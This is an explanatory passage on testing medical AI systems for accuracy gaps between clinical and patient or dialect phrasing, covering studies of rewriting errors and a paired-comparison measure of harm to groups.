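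Rewriting a whole message creates more opportunities for error. When Singh and colleagues had models rewrite each patient's account in clinical language before answering, the average accuracy gap between clinical and patient voices fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points. But 34% of the rewritten patient accounts stated an age the patient had not given, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained an invented dose, vital sign or laboratory value. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. They recommend keeping the original account visible to the clinician and allowing the rewrite to state only values that appear in the original.

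Some errors leave no misspelling to correct. Dictation software may write "hydralazine" when the speaker said "hydroxyzine", and only the rest of the message, such as a mention of itching, can reveal the mistake. Dialect can cause the same problem. In Scots, "greeting" can mean crying, so "the baby's been greeting all night" describes a baby in distress, though every word is in a standard English dictionary.

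### Comparisons that reveal harm to a group

Average accuracy can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose a system misses 10% of emergencies written in standard English and 30% of those written in a dialect that 5% of users write. The overall miss rate is 11%, only one percentage point above the rate for standard English.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in errors that cancel out. In the tests on patients' questions, Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy did not change, even though models more often wrongly recommended less care. Models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after the researchers added extra spaces to the questions.

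A paired comparison can reveal such harm. Researchers write each message in standard English and in the form a particular group uses, then count the pairs in which the model handles only one version correctly. For a group with *n* pairs, the net harm is:

(*b* − *c*) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of messages the model handles correctly only in standard English, and *c* is the number it handles correctly only in the group's form. If *b* is 24 and *c* is 4 among 200 emergencies, the model misses 20 more emergencies in the group's form than in standard English, which is 10% of the total. If both are 20, the model misses the same number in each form, but the outcome still depends on the form in 20% of cases, so a report should give both counts.

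Researchers need to count results separately for emergencies, harmless requests and ambiguous words. Otherwise, a drop in refusals could hide a rise in missed dangers. They should also run each message twice unchanged, to measure random variation, and once with typing errors, to separate the effects of dialect from those of noise in general.

The accuracy gap between clinical and patient voices can narrow without much improvement for patient voices. When Singh and colleagues told models to ignore the patient's way of speaking, the gap narrowed by 14%, but accuracy for patient voices barely improved and accuracy for the clinical voice fell. Converting each account into a fixed form with fields for symptoms and medications halved the gap but lowered accuracy for patient voices by 3.2 points.

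When a test compares a text with its dialect translation, the two versions must mean the same thing. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), an annotator checked whether all 546 components translated into African American Vernacular English (AAVE) kept their meaning, sounded natural and avoided stereotypes. Even a careful translation may differ from what people actually write, so *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses a separate set of naturally written questions as well as synthetic pairs. It tests whether search systems find the right reply from a doctor to a health question.
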